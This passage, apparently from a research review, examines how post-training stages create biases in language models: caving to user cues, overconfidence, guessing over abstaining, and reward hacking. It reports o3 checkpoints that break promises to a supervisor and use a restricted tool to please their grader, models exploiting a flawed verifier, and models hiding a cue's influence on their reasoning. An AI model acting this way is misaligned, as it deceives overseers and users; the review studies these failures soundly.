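In plain text, a format that both the base and tuned versions can handle, tuning significantly reduced caving in four of the six models. It increased caving in OLMo 2, but that increase was no longer significant when Gupta and colleagues scored the written answers instead of the letter probabilities. Tests in chat format alone would suggest that tuning increased caving in four of the models, but four of the base models barely answer correctly in that format, so they have few correct answers for a cue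 to change.

A model can therefore follow cues without training from raters or verifiers. Evidence from inside the models also supports this. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which control how much information from each earlier token reaches the current position. Gupta and colleagues looked for the heads responsible for following cues by replacing a head's output on the cued prompt with its output on the uncued one. In three of five tuned models, doing this for eight heads restored 69% to 92% of the answers that cues had changed. Doing it for eight random heads restored at most 8%.

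The four cue types mostly work through the same attention heads. In the two models where the team tested this, heads chosen using three types of cue restored 60% to 98% of the answers changed by the fourth. So a model seems to follow a user's guess in much the same way as it follows a wrongly marked example, even though raters would have no social reason to reward it for following the example.

The team also copied the base model's weights for six of these heads into the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3. The caving rate hardly changed, from 80% to between 81% and 82%. Tuning could still have changed what other layers pass to these heads. The heads matter less outside multiple choice. On open questions, restoring them recovered only 16% of the correct answers Gemma-2-2B had abandoned and 7% of those Llama had abandoned.

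### Two hundred ordinary examples

A base model that can already follow cues may need very little tuning to follow them as an assistant. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 200 generic examples of an assistant answering requests, none of which contained a cue. They then tested it in chat format on questions where Meta's own tuned Llama gives in to the cue. Their model chose the cued answer 86% to 94% of the time, depending on the sample of examples. The SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, trained on 939,000 examples, chose it 80% of the time. Even tuning on 200 coding examples produced a rate of 81% to 91%. These rates include questions that the models couldn't answer without the cue, so they overstate how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

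Some of the effect appears without any training. On similar questions, putting eight ordinary user-assistant exchanges before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%. On 383 questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, the exchanges raised susceptibility from 0.06 to 0.14. With the same exchanges written without the chat roles, susceptibility was only 0.04.

Even without preference data, chat roles may lead the model to predict what a helpful assistant would say, and such an assistant often accepts what the user says. Human raters could still have an indirect influence, because a base model may have learned how assistants behave partly from web pages that contain answers by models tuned on human feedback.

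### From DPO to RLVR

Gupta and colleagues then compared each model's DPO checkpoint with its final checkpoint, which had also been trained with RLVR. The table gives the change in susceptibility for all 13 tests.

| Questions | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded cues | +0.075 | −0.001 | +0.074 | +0.015 | +0.031 |
| Four main cue types | +0.050 | | +0.053 | +0.009 | +0.036 |
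| Two further cue types | +0.071 | | +0.036 | | |
| Arithmetic | +0.045 | | +0.116 | | |

Susceptibility rose in 12 of the 13 tests, and 11 of those increases remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The models did not become reliably less confident on questions without a cue, so growing uncertainty probably does not explain the increases.

Bias did not rise in one test, on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, but this is weak evidence that larger models are immune. Relative to the size of the weights, the RLVR stage changed that model's weights 45 times less than it changed those of the 8-billion-parameter version, so almost any behaviour would have stayed the same.

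The rise extends beyond agreeing with users. Among the four main cue types, Tülu 3 8B's susceptibility rose most for the wrong example, by 0.132. It rose by only 0.009 for the suggested answer, which is indistinguishable from zero. Susceptibility to that cue may have had little room to rise, because the model already gave the suggested answer most of the time after DPO. It did rise clearly with the milder wordings of the graded set.

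These results show that a bias can grow during a stage whose reward comes from a verifier, but not that the verifier's reward caused the growth. Showing that would require a second run from the same DPO checkpoint with random rewards, which the study doesn't include. Preferences may also have had a small influence on Tülu 3 during RLVR, because the network that predicts its rewards probably started as a preference reward model. More RLVR also doesn't necessarily mean a more susceptible model. The 13B OLMo 2 had three rounds of RLVR, but its increases in susceptibility were the smallest apart from the 70B result.

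The rest of the training recipe can matter more than this stage. Meta's tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Tülu 3 8B share a base model, but the susceptibility of Meta's model is 0.15 to 0.16 lower, about twice Tülu 3 8B's largest rise in the 13 tests. Meta tunes its chat models on human feedback, so human feedback evidently doesn't always make a model highly susceptible. But the two recipes differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show whether human feedback made Meta's model more resistant.

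The effect of preference tuning on cue-following is less clear than that of RLVR. Zephyr's susceptibility rose by 0.049 from SFT to DPO, its final training stage, but with only 100 questions this could easily be due to chance.

### What changed inside the model

To find out how the RLVR stage strengthened cues, Gupta and colleagues exchanged attention patterns between checkpoints. An attention pattern records how much weight a head gives to each earlier token. The team ran the same prompt through the DPO and final checkpoints, then reran one of them with the other's patterns in six middle layers. Everything else stayed the same. They calculated the share of the difference that moved with the patterns:

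$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

*S* is susceptibility, and the donor is the checkpoint that supplies the patterns. Suppose the DPO checkpoint has a susceptibility of 0.40 and the final one 0.48. If the DPO checkpoint reaches 0.456 with the final checkpoint's patterns, then *M* is 0.056/0.08 = 0.70.

For suggested answers, *M* was 0.72 for swaps in one direction and 0.73 in the other in Tülu 3 8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo 2 7B. The models still answered the uncued questions correctly. Most of the rise in susceptibility therefore comes from a change in what the middle layers attend to.

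As a control, the team swapped patterns in random sets of layers. This should have had little effect, but two of the sets in Tülu 3 moved 63% to 74% of the difference. Both included a layer with one of the main cue-following heads. After the team excluded that layer, none of 20 new random sets per model moved as much as 30%. The team noticed the problem on the same 57 questions it used for the main Tülu 3 result, so the test is worth repeating on new ones.

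The same middle layers already affect susceptibility in the Llama base model. Susceptibility fell from 0.18 to 0.05 when Gupta and colleagues removed these layers' attention to the cue, and rose to 0.23 when they quadrupled that attention. RLVR thus seems to have strengthened something the base model could already do.

### When the model reasons first

RLVR rewards a model for the answer it reaches after writing out a solution, but most of these tests record its answer before it has written anything. In a smaller comparison, Gupta and colleagues had Tülu 3 8B either answer at once or reason first. They kept only questions it answered correctly both ways without a cue. The table shows how often it switched to X when told "I think the answer is X".

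| Checkpoint | Arithmetic, at once | Arithmetic, after reasoning | Knowledge, at once | Knowledge, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 79% | 19% | 88% | 63% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 1% | 96% | 65% |
| Both together | 84% | 10% | 92% | 64% |

Reasoning almost eliminated caving on arithmetic, where the model can calculate the answer from the question. It helped much less on knowledge questions, probably because reasoning can't supply a fact the model isn't sure it remembers.

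On arithmetic questions, the model caves more after RLVR when it answers immediately, but much less when it reasons first. Studies that tested only immediate answers and studies that allowed reasoning would therefore reach opposite conclusions about RLVR's effect on this bias. The questions behind the two rows may differ slightly, but a fall from 19% to 1% is large. On knowledge questions, RLVR made almost no difference when the model reasoned first.

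When Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 reasoned and then gave in to the cue, they didn't acknowledge its influence. A keyword search of 109 such answers to knowledge questions flagged two possible mentions of the cue, but neither referred to it. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a professor's influence far more often, so an RLVR stage alone doesn't seem to make a model disclose what influenced its answer.

### A bias that arrives with preference pairs

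Other biases appear at a different stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences affect its prediction of a coin flip. In each prompt, a user says a coin will decide whether they request a harmless task or a harmful one, then starts to report the result. The text stops just before "heads" or "tails", and the model predicts the next word.

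A fair coin gives each task an even chance. The bias score is the probability the model assigns to the result that leads to the harmless task minus the probability it assigns to the other result, averaged over 400 prompts. The prompts vary the order of the tasks and which side of the coin goes with which task, so any tendency to favor the word "heads" cancels out. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct scored 0.66, meaning it gave the harmless outcome an average probability of 83%. The error resembles wishful thinking in people, who may overestimate the chance of an outcome they want.

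In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, this bias was close to zero in the base model and after SFT, then rose sharply at DPO. RLVR left it unchanged in plain text and increased it in chat format. OLMo 3 32B Think also went through SFT, DPO and RLVR but never acquired the bias.

Nguyen attributes the difference to what the preference pairs compare. The pairs for Instruct rank answers to chat requests, so they can favour harmless behaviour. The pairs for Think contrast a strong reasoner's answers with a weak one's on reasoning tasks. This explanation is plausible, and it shows why "after DPO" is a poor description of what a model has learned. But Instruct and Think also differ in their SFT examples, so a better test would be to train the same SFT checkpoint separately on each set of pairs.

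This bias appeared when the model learned from preferences, as the rater-transfer hypothesis predicts. But people judged almost none of the preference pairs for Instruct, so neither this bias nor the rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy at the same stage can be traced to human raters.

### Biases already present after SFT

Some biases depend less on either kind of reward because SFT has already established them. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models settle on one answer when many would be acceptable. They gave OLMo 3 7B 4,442 prompts that asked for a random choice, such as naming a popular butterfly, and sampled 30 answers to each. They counted a prompt as biased if one answer made up more than 65% of the samples.

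| Checkpoint | Biased prompts | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 17.8% | |
| After SFT | 35.8% | 18.0 |
| After DPO | 46.2% | 10.4 |
| After RLVR | 51.5% | 5.3 |

The bias grew at every stage, most during SFT. Part of that first increase may come from the test itself, because Vo and colleagues based the prompts on examples from the model's SFT data and had to use a different prompt format for the pretrained model.

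Each request was also rephrased as 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. After SFT, the model still named the monarch butterfly in 93% of these situations. It gave 42 in 73% of samples when asked directly for a random number, but in only 13% when the request was rephrased. From the pretrained model to the model after RLVR, the share of prompts with biases that survived rephrasing rose from 9.8% to 12.6%, while the share with biases tied to the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Later training therefore mostly made the model more repetitive in response to particular wordings and added few preferences that hold across situations.

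Trust in impossible statistics changed far less. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagree about a figure, such as a company's customer retention rate. One analyst describes a sound method but sometimes reports impossible results. For example, the analyst gives a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts, when a sample of that size would give roughly 73.3% to 76.7%.

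The researchers measured how far the model's own estimate moved toward the analyst's:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the other sources. If the others average 80%, the analyst says 50% and the model answers 59%, reliance is (59 − 80)/(50 − 80) = 0.70. The table shows how much more OLMo 3 relied on the analyst when the method suited the task than when it didn't, and when the statistics were possible rather than impossible.

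| Checkpoint | Suitable method minus unsuitable method | Valid statistics minus impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| After DPO | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| After RLVR, version 3.0 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| After RLVR, version 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Pradhan and Goley describe the model as getting steadily better at recognising unsuitable methods, although it got slightly worse at the DPO stage. It hardly learned to discount impossible statistics at any stage. The final version could recognise them, since it identified the impossible confidence interval in 97% of cases when asked to review the claim in isolation. Thinking didn't solve the problem in four other models, which relied almost equally on valid and impossible statistics whether thinking was on or off.

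Pradhan and Goley suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't help with this kind of check because it teaches a model to reason from the numbers in a problem, not to question them. A verifier rewards the right conclusion from the stated facts, and the facts in school problems are rarely impossible.

Habits from accidents in the SFT data can also survive a reward that should discourage them. Murray, Qi and colleagues traced several such habits in Tülu 3 (*Chunky Post-Training*, 2026). One set of maths examples often used the typesetting language LaTeX in its problems and a Python library in its solutions. Tülu 3 can't run that library, but it learned to write code for it and invent the output. Adding LaTeX to other maths problems increased this behaviour by 50% and lowered accuracy. The habit persisted through RLVR on mathematics, even though many of the invented results were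 wrong.

Murray and colleagues also followed three other habits through the training of Tülu 3 8B, including giving very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. DPO and RLVR sometimes strengthened a habit and sometimes weakened it, with no clear pattern, but did not generally remove it. Three habits are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to assume that Tülu 3's other biases would change as cue-following did.

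### Learning to please a grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to try to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this in checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. A model trying to satisfy its grader behaves identically to one trying to help its user as long as the grader rewards what the user wants, so the researchers had to distinguish the two.

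They did this by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a compact way of writing loops in Python and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Their shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

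$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{rival prefers } f)$$

where *f* is the compact style and the rival is the user or another authority, which always prefers the opposite of what the grader prefers. If the first copy uses the compact style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero.

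Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap tended to grow during training. It stayed comparatively flat when neither party was the grader, for instance when users disagreed with a fictional European law, so the growth was not simply due to later checkpoints learning the documents better or becoming more obedient to everyone.

The change also affected honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

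| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

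Pleasing a grader is closely related to sycophancy, though it is not a cognitive bias in the usual sense. Under RLHF, the score reflects what raters like, so a model that aims for a high score may appear to flatter people. With a verifier, the same aim could lead it to break a promise in order to pass a test. A model can probably learn to please a grader without human raters, but the o3 result doesn't prove this, because the researchers' definition of a grader includes learned reward models, which may carry raters' preferences.

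### Why the stages disagree

Cue-following grew during RLVR, the preference for harmless outcomes mostly arrived with DPO, and the decisiveness that Ge and colleagues measured in gambles was largely in place after SFT. These biases developed at different stages partly because each stage directly affects only the behaviour that its data rewards or penalises. For example, preference pairs about chat requests can favour harmless answers in a way that a program that checks sums cannot.

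A verifier never rewards a wrong answer for matching a hint, so the rise in cue-following may be a side effect of learning to use the prompt. In a typical maths problem, almost everything in the text is true and relevant. Half of the RLVR prompts for Tülu 3 were instructions with a checkable constraint, so attending closely to the user's text also helped the model earn rewards. The change in attention fits this account. So does a test on Gemma-2-2B, in which Gupta and colleagues reduced the model's attention to the cue to a tenth of its original level. This removed 75% of the caving that a wrong cue had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that a correct cue had added. If using correct hints and falling for wrong ones depend on the same mechanism, rewarding the model for one could strengthen its tendency to do both.

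Researchers could test this by training two copies of a DPO checkpoint with the same verifier, one on ordinary problems and one on problems with misleading hints. If the explanation is right, susceptibility should rise in the first copy and fall in the second. They could also train a third copy with random rewards to measure how much of any change comes from the updating alone.

Repeated answers probably become more common for a different reason. Both DPO and RLVR can concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, even on topics unrelated to the training, such as butterflies. The 65% threshold may exaggerate the effect. If a model's most common answer rises from 60% to 70% of samples, the prompt is reclassified from unbiased to biased, even though the most common answer is the same.

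The tests also differ in whether the model can reason first. The coin-flip test measures how the model predicts the user's words without reasoning. OLMo 3 could reason before answering in the test of impossible statistics, but most of the cue tests allowed no reasoning. Since the effect of RLVR on arithmetic caving reversed once Tülu 3 could reason, some of the disagreement between results for different biases may disappear if researchers test them all in the same way. OLMo 3 would be a good model to start with, because its Instruct and Think versions both have public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

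## Overconfidence and other biases that a verifier can create

Cue-following probably grew during RLVR as a side effect, but overconfidence is more closely connected to the reward. People are overconfident when they are surer of their answers than their accuracy justifies, and language models often make the same error. Both kinds of reward can lead to it. Preference reward models tend to score confident-sounding answers higher, and a verifier rewards a lucky guess as much as an answer the model knew.

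### How researchers measure confidence

A test of overconfidence doesn't need a control prompt and a treatment prompt. Researchers ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, then compare its replies with its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

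Here the *N* answers are sorted by stated confidence into bins *B_m*. For each bin, acc is the share of correct answers and conf is the average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The gap is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

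A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average of (*q* − *c*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model that always states 60% scores 0.24, while one that states 100% for every correct answer and 0% for every wrong one scores 0, the best possible.

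### Reward models that prefer certainty

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour confident answers. They added a confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and a score from 0 to 3 to another copy. A reward model built on Llama 3 consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the answer was bad. A model trained with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model, did the same.

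Raters probably didn't teach this preference directly, because ordinary preference datasets seldom contain written confidence scores. The reward models may have generalised from raters' liking for a confident tone, or the preference may come from pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that the reward is biased, but not that raters caused the bias.

Leng and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B with PPO against reward models, starting each run from the same SFT checkpoint. In one run, no prompt included a request for a confidence score. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did. A third run used the same prompts as the second with a corrected reward model, which they had fine-tuned to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The table shows the calibration error on three benchmarks when the model answered without reasoning first.

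| Training | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.431 |
| PPO, no prompts ask for confidence | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.495 |
| Same prompts, corrected reward model | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.385 |

The last two runs differ only in the reward model, and their accuracy was within three percentage points of each other on each benchmark. The ordinary reward model's bias toward confidence therefore very likely caused most of the extra error. Correcting the reward model also helped Mistral-7B on these benchmarks, but less.

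The paper's results give less support to its broader claim that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse than SFT alone. For Llama3-8B, calibration error was lower after PPO in nine of 12 comparisons. One reason is that accuracy improved, and a model that always states nearly 100% confidence will look better calibrated when it gets more answers right. On grade-school maths with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

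### A reward that doesn't depend on confidence

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average, whether the model's output gives a confidence of 60%, 100% or no confidence estimate at all. Training on this reward therefore doesn't directly favor any level of stated confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the binary reward:

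$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

With *p* = 0.6, stating 60% confidence earns an average reward of 0.36. Stating 100% earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, so exaggerating now lowers the average reward.

Damani and colleagues prove two properties of this reward. For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence, *q*, equals the chance of being right, *p*. Among answers where the two are equal, the average reward is highest for the one most likely to be correct. Both properties follow from the formula, because the term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* equals *p*, and the remaining *p*² grows with *p*.

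Some other standard penalties for miscalibration lack the second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns an average reward of 0.5 + ln(0.5) = −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with confidence near zero, earns about 0, so the model would get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. The squared penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1, the reward for being right.

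### The HotpotQA experiment

To test the two rewards, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of these paragraphs, so the text often lacked the information needed to answer. A program checked whether each answer exactly matched the reference. They started from the base model, which had no preference tuning, and trained it with GRPO. However, its pretraining text may have contained answers written by tuned assistants.

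The table gives accuracy and calibration error on HotpotQA and on average over six other benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Modified reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The results for the model trained with the binary reward are what one would expect if it always stated a confidence of about 100%. Its calibration error and Brier score would then both equal its share of wrong answers, which was 37% on HotpotQA, the training task, and 46% on the other tasks. The reported Brier scores are 0.37 and 0.46. This would explain why the binary reward seems to have improved calibration on the training task and harmed it elsewhere. The model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right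 answers from wrong ones.

If the base model was consistently overconfident, its figures imply an average confidence of about 93% on both sets of tasks, so RLVR probably raised confidence on both. On HotpotQA, the training task, accuracy rose by 23 percentage points, more than confidence did, so overconfidence fell. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed, so overconfidence grew. Testing only on HotpotQA would have suggested that RLVR reduces overconfidence.

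A second experiment, on 15,000 maths problems, had a similar result. The binary reward lowered calibration error on maths from 0.39 to 0.26 but raised it on other tasks from 0.45 to 0.49. The modified reward lowered it to 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on other tasks.

The way the researchers asked for confidence also matters. The binary-reward model never stated a confidence during training. At test time, the researchers added an unfinished sentence about confidence to its answer and let it fill in the number. The modified-reward model first wrote an analysis of what might be wrong. When the binary-reward model wrote such an analysis, its errors fell to 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 on the other tasks, about the same as the base model's 0.40. When the modified-reward model skipped the analysis, its errors were still only 0.09 and 0.26. The reward clearly has a larger effect than the analysis, but the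 rise from 0.40 to 0.46 may depend partly on the prompt.

### Further evidence that RLVR raises confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with thinking off, and tracked its confidence on the 2024 AIME during training. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Calibration error, counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

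Accuracy also improved, so confidence must have risen faster, which makes this better evidence of growing overconfidence than the HotpotQA result. But it covers only one model and one competition with 30 problems. Qwen3-8B had also learned from larger models that had been preference-tuned, which could help explain its high initial confidence, but the increase came during training on a verifier's reward.

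A binary reward allows a model to put all its probability on a single response but doesn't require it, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward. Ma and colleagues' explanation for the increase, that any policy with the highest possible average correctness must put all its probability on one response, is therefore too strong. Concentration is still likely in practice because, as Dymetman argues, real networks under pressure for correctness tend to settle on a few accepted answers. A model that concentrates its probability this way on its training problems may then do the same on new problems that it gets wrong.

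The modified reward worked less well on the AIME than on HotpotQA. Ma and colleagues found that it reduced overconfidence but also lowered accuracy compared with ordinary GRPO. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the best possible policy, not how easily training can reach it. Their own method rewards the reasoning and the confidence statement separately, and each reward updates only the tokens in its part of the response. Across five maths benchmarks, it matched GRPO's accuracy and had a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B.

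### How the shape of the reward changes the bias

The most direct evidence that the reward matters comes from Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained copies of the same model on the same questions with the same correctness check, and varied only how the reward depended on stated confidence.

Some of their rewards penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. One gives *q* for a correct answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is again the stated confidence. The table shows how much reward a model loses on average by stating the wrong confidence for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

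| Reward | Loss from stating 80% | Loss from stating 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Binary minus squared error | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| *q* if right, *q* + ln(1 − *q*) if wrong | 0.077 | 0.038 |

Tan and colleagues found that small Qwen and Gemma models were most overconfident when trained with a binary reward, and that overconfidence tended to shrink as the reward penalised overstatement more heavily. The exception was Qwen3-4B on one maths dataset, where many answers had an invalid format, which distorted the accuracy figures.

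Rater preferences didn't differ between these runs, so the differences in overconfidence come from the reward. The tests of cue-following lacked this kind of controlled comparison. But the comparison doesn't show how much overconfidence the binary reward adds and how much it fails to remove.

Some of the problem exists before reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a base model's stated confidence already clusters on a handful of values, and that right and wrong answers often share the same value. Neither GRPO nor the methods of Damani's and Ma's teams spread the values out. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that this clustering limits later training. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model sometimes writes, so a model that never states 40% can't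 earn a reward for doing so. The paper adds a round of SFT before reinforcement learning to teach the model a wider range of confidence values, which improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

A badly designed reward can also teach a model to give up. If the penalty in the modified reward is doubled, an answer with honest confidence *p* earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model earns more by failing on any question it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. Compared with the binary reward, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. When the reward depended only on calibration, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. In such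 cases, the model may answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

### Fewer refusals and more guesses

A binary reward also favours guessing over admitting ignorance. "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average. Over many questions, this could train a model to stop declining to answer.

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted how many factual questions various models left unanswered. They computed accuracy and calibration error only on questions that all the models in a group had attempted.

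| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B reasoning model with RL | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B reasoning model with RL | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
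| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The reasoning models left far fewer questions unanswered than the chat models. Tu and colleagues describe this as a drawback of RLVR, but note that SFT on reasoning can have similar effects. In the Qwen groups, reinforcement learning can't have directly caused the drop in unanswered questions, because the distilled models learned only by imitating R1 and already attempted nearly every question. The models trained with reinforcement learning attempted about as many questions as the distilled models and were slightly better calibrated.

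Even SFT on reasoning may not have removed a habit of abstaining, because the two distilled models may never have had one. DeepSeek trained them from Qwen's base models, not from the Instruct versions in the table, and Alibaba's tuning may have taught the Instruct models to decline. If preference tuning was responsible, human feedback would have reduced guessing in this case. The count also includes any response without an extractable answer, so some of the difference could be due to format.

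A model can attempt more questions without being worse calibrated. DeepSeek's R1 left 81 questions unanswered and V3 left 480, yet R1 was both more accurate and better calibrated on the questions both answered. But R1 had much other training besides RLVR, and the models that attempted more questions had modest accuracy on the ones the others left unanswered.

A different reward can make abstaining worthwhile. Tan and colleagues build on a scoring rule by Kalai and colleagues (2026), in which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a chosen threshold. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer earns −3. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance, it would average +0.2, so it should answer.

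### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Real verifiers, unlike those considered so far, sometimes misjudge correctness. For example, they may accept a program that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. A model can learn to exploit such mistakes, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. A model that has learned a general aim of pleasing its grader might exploit mistakes across many tasks, but reward hacking doesn't require such an aim.

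Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show how a flawed verifier can create a bias in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of its answer. Each prompt also contained a hint, which was an incorrect answer with the right last two digits. SFT first taught the model to produce a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

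The verifier here systematically accepts copied hints, so training makes copying more common. A rater's bias can enter a model in much the same way, since training against a biased reward model can make agreement more common. In both cases, the reward rises while the answers get worse. Horter and colleagues saw similar amplification with simulated raters.

Moya and colleagues also derive when accepted errors gain on correct answers. Let *p_H* be the probability of an accepted error and *p_G* that of a correct answer. In an idealised version of training with very small steps and a verifier that accepts every correct answer,

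$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2\Big]$$

Here *p* is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and *h* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Each *s* is the direction to move the network's parameters to make one group of answers more probable. The groups are accepted errors (*H*), correct answers (*G*) and rejected answers (*N*).

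The second term in the brackets is never negative, and it grows with *h*. Errors that are already common contribute more to each update, which can make them even more common. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct ones. In simulations, correctness fell throughout when errors initially made up half of the accepted answers, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and kept rising when they made up 10%.

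The training record can't show whether the verifier accepted wrong answers. If the verifier gives the same verdicts when every accepted answer is correct as when some are wrong, every reward and update will be identical, so no analysis of them can tell the two cases apart. Data from the same biased raters would have the same limitation. An independent check of the answers helps. When Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to adjust training, accuracy on the digit task reached 95.2%.

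### How verifier errors differ from rater bias

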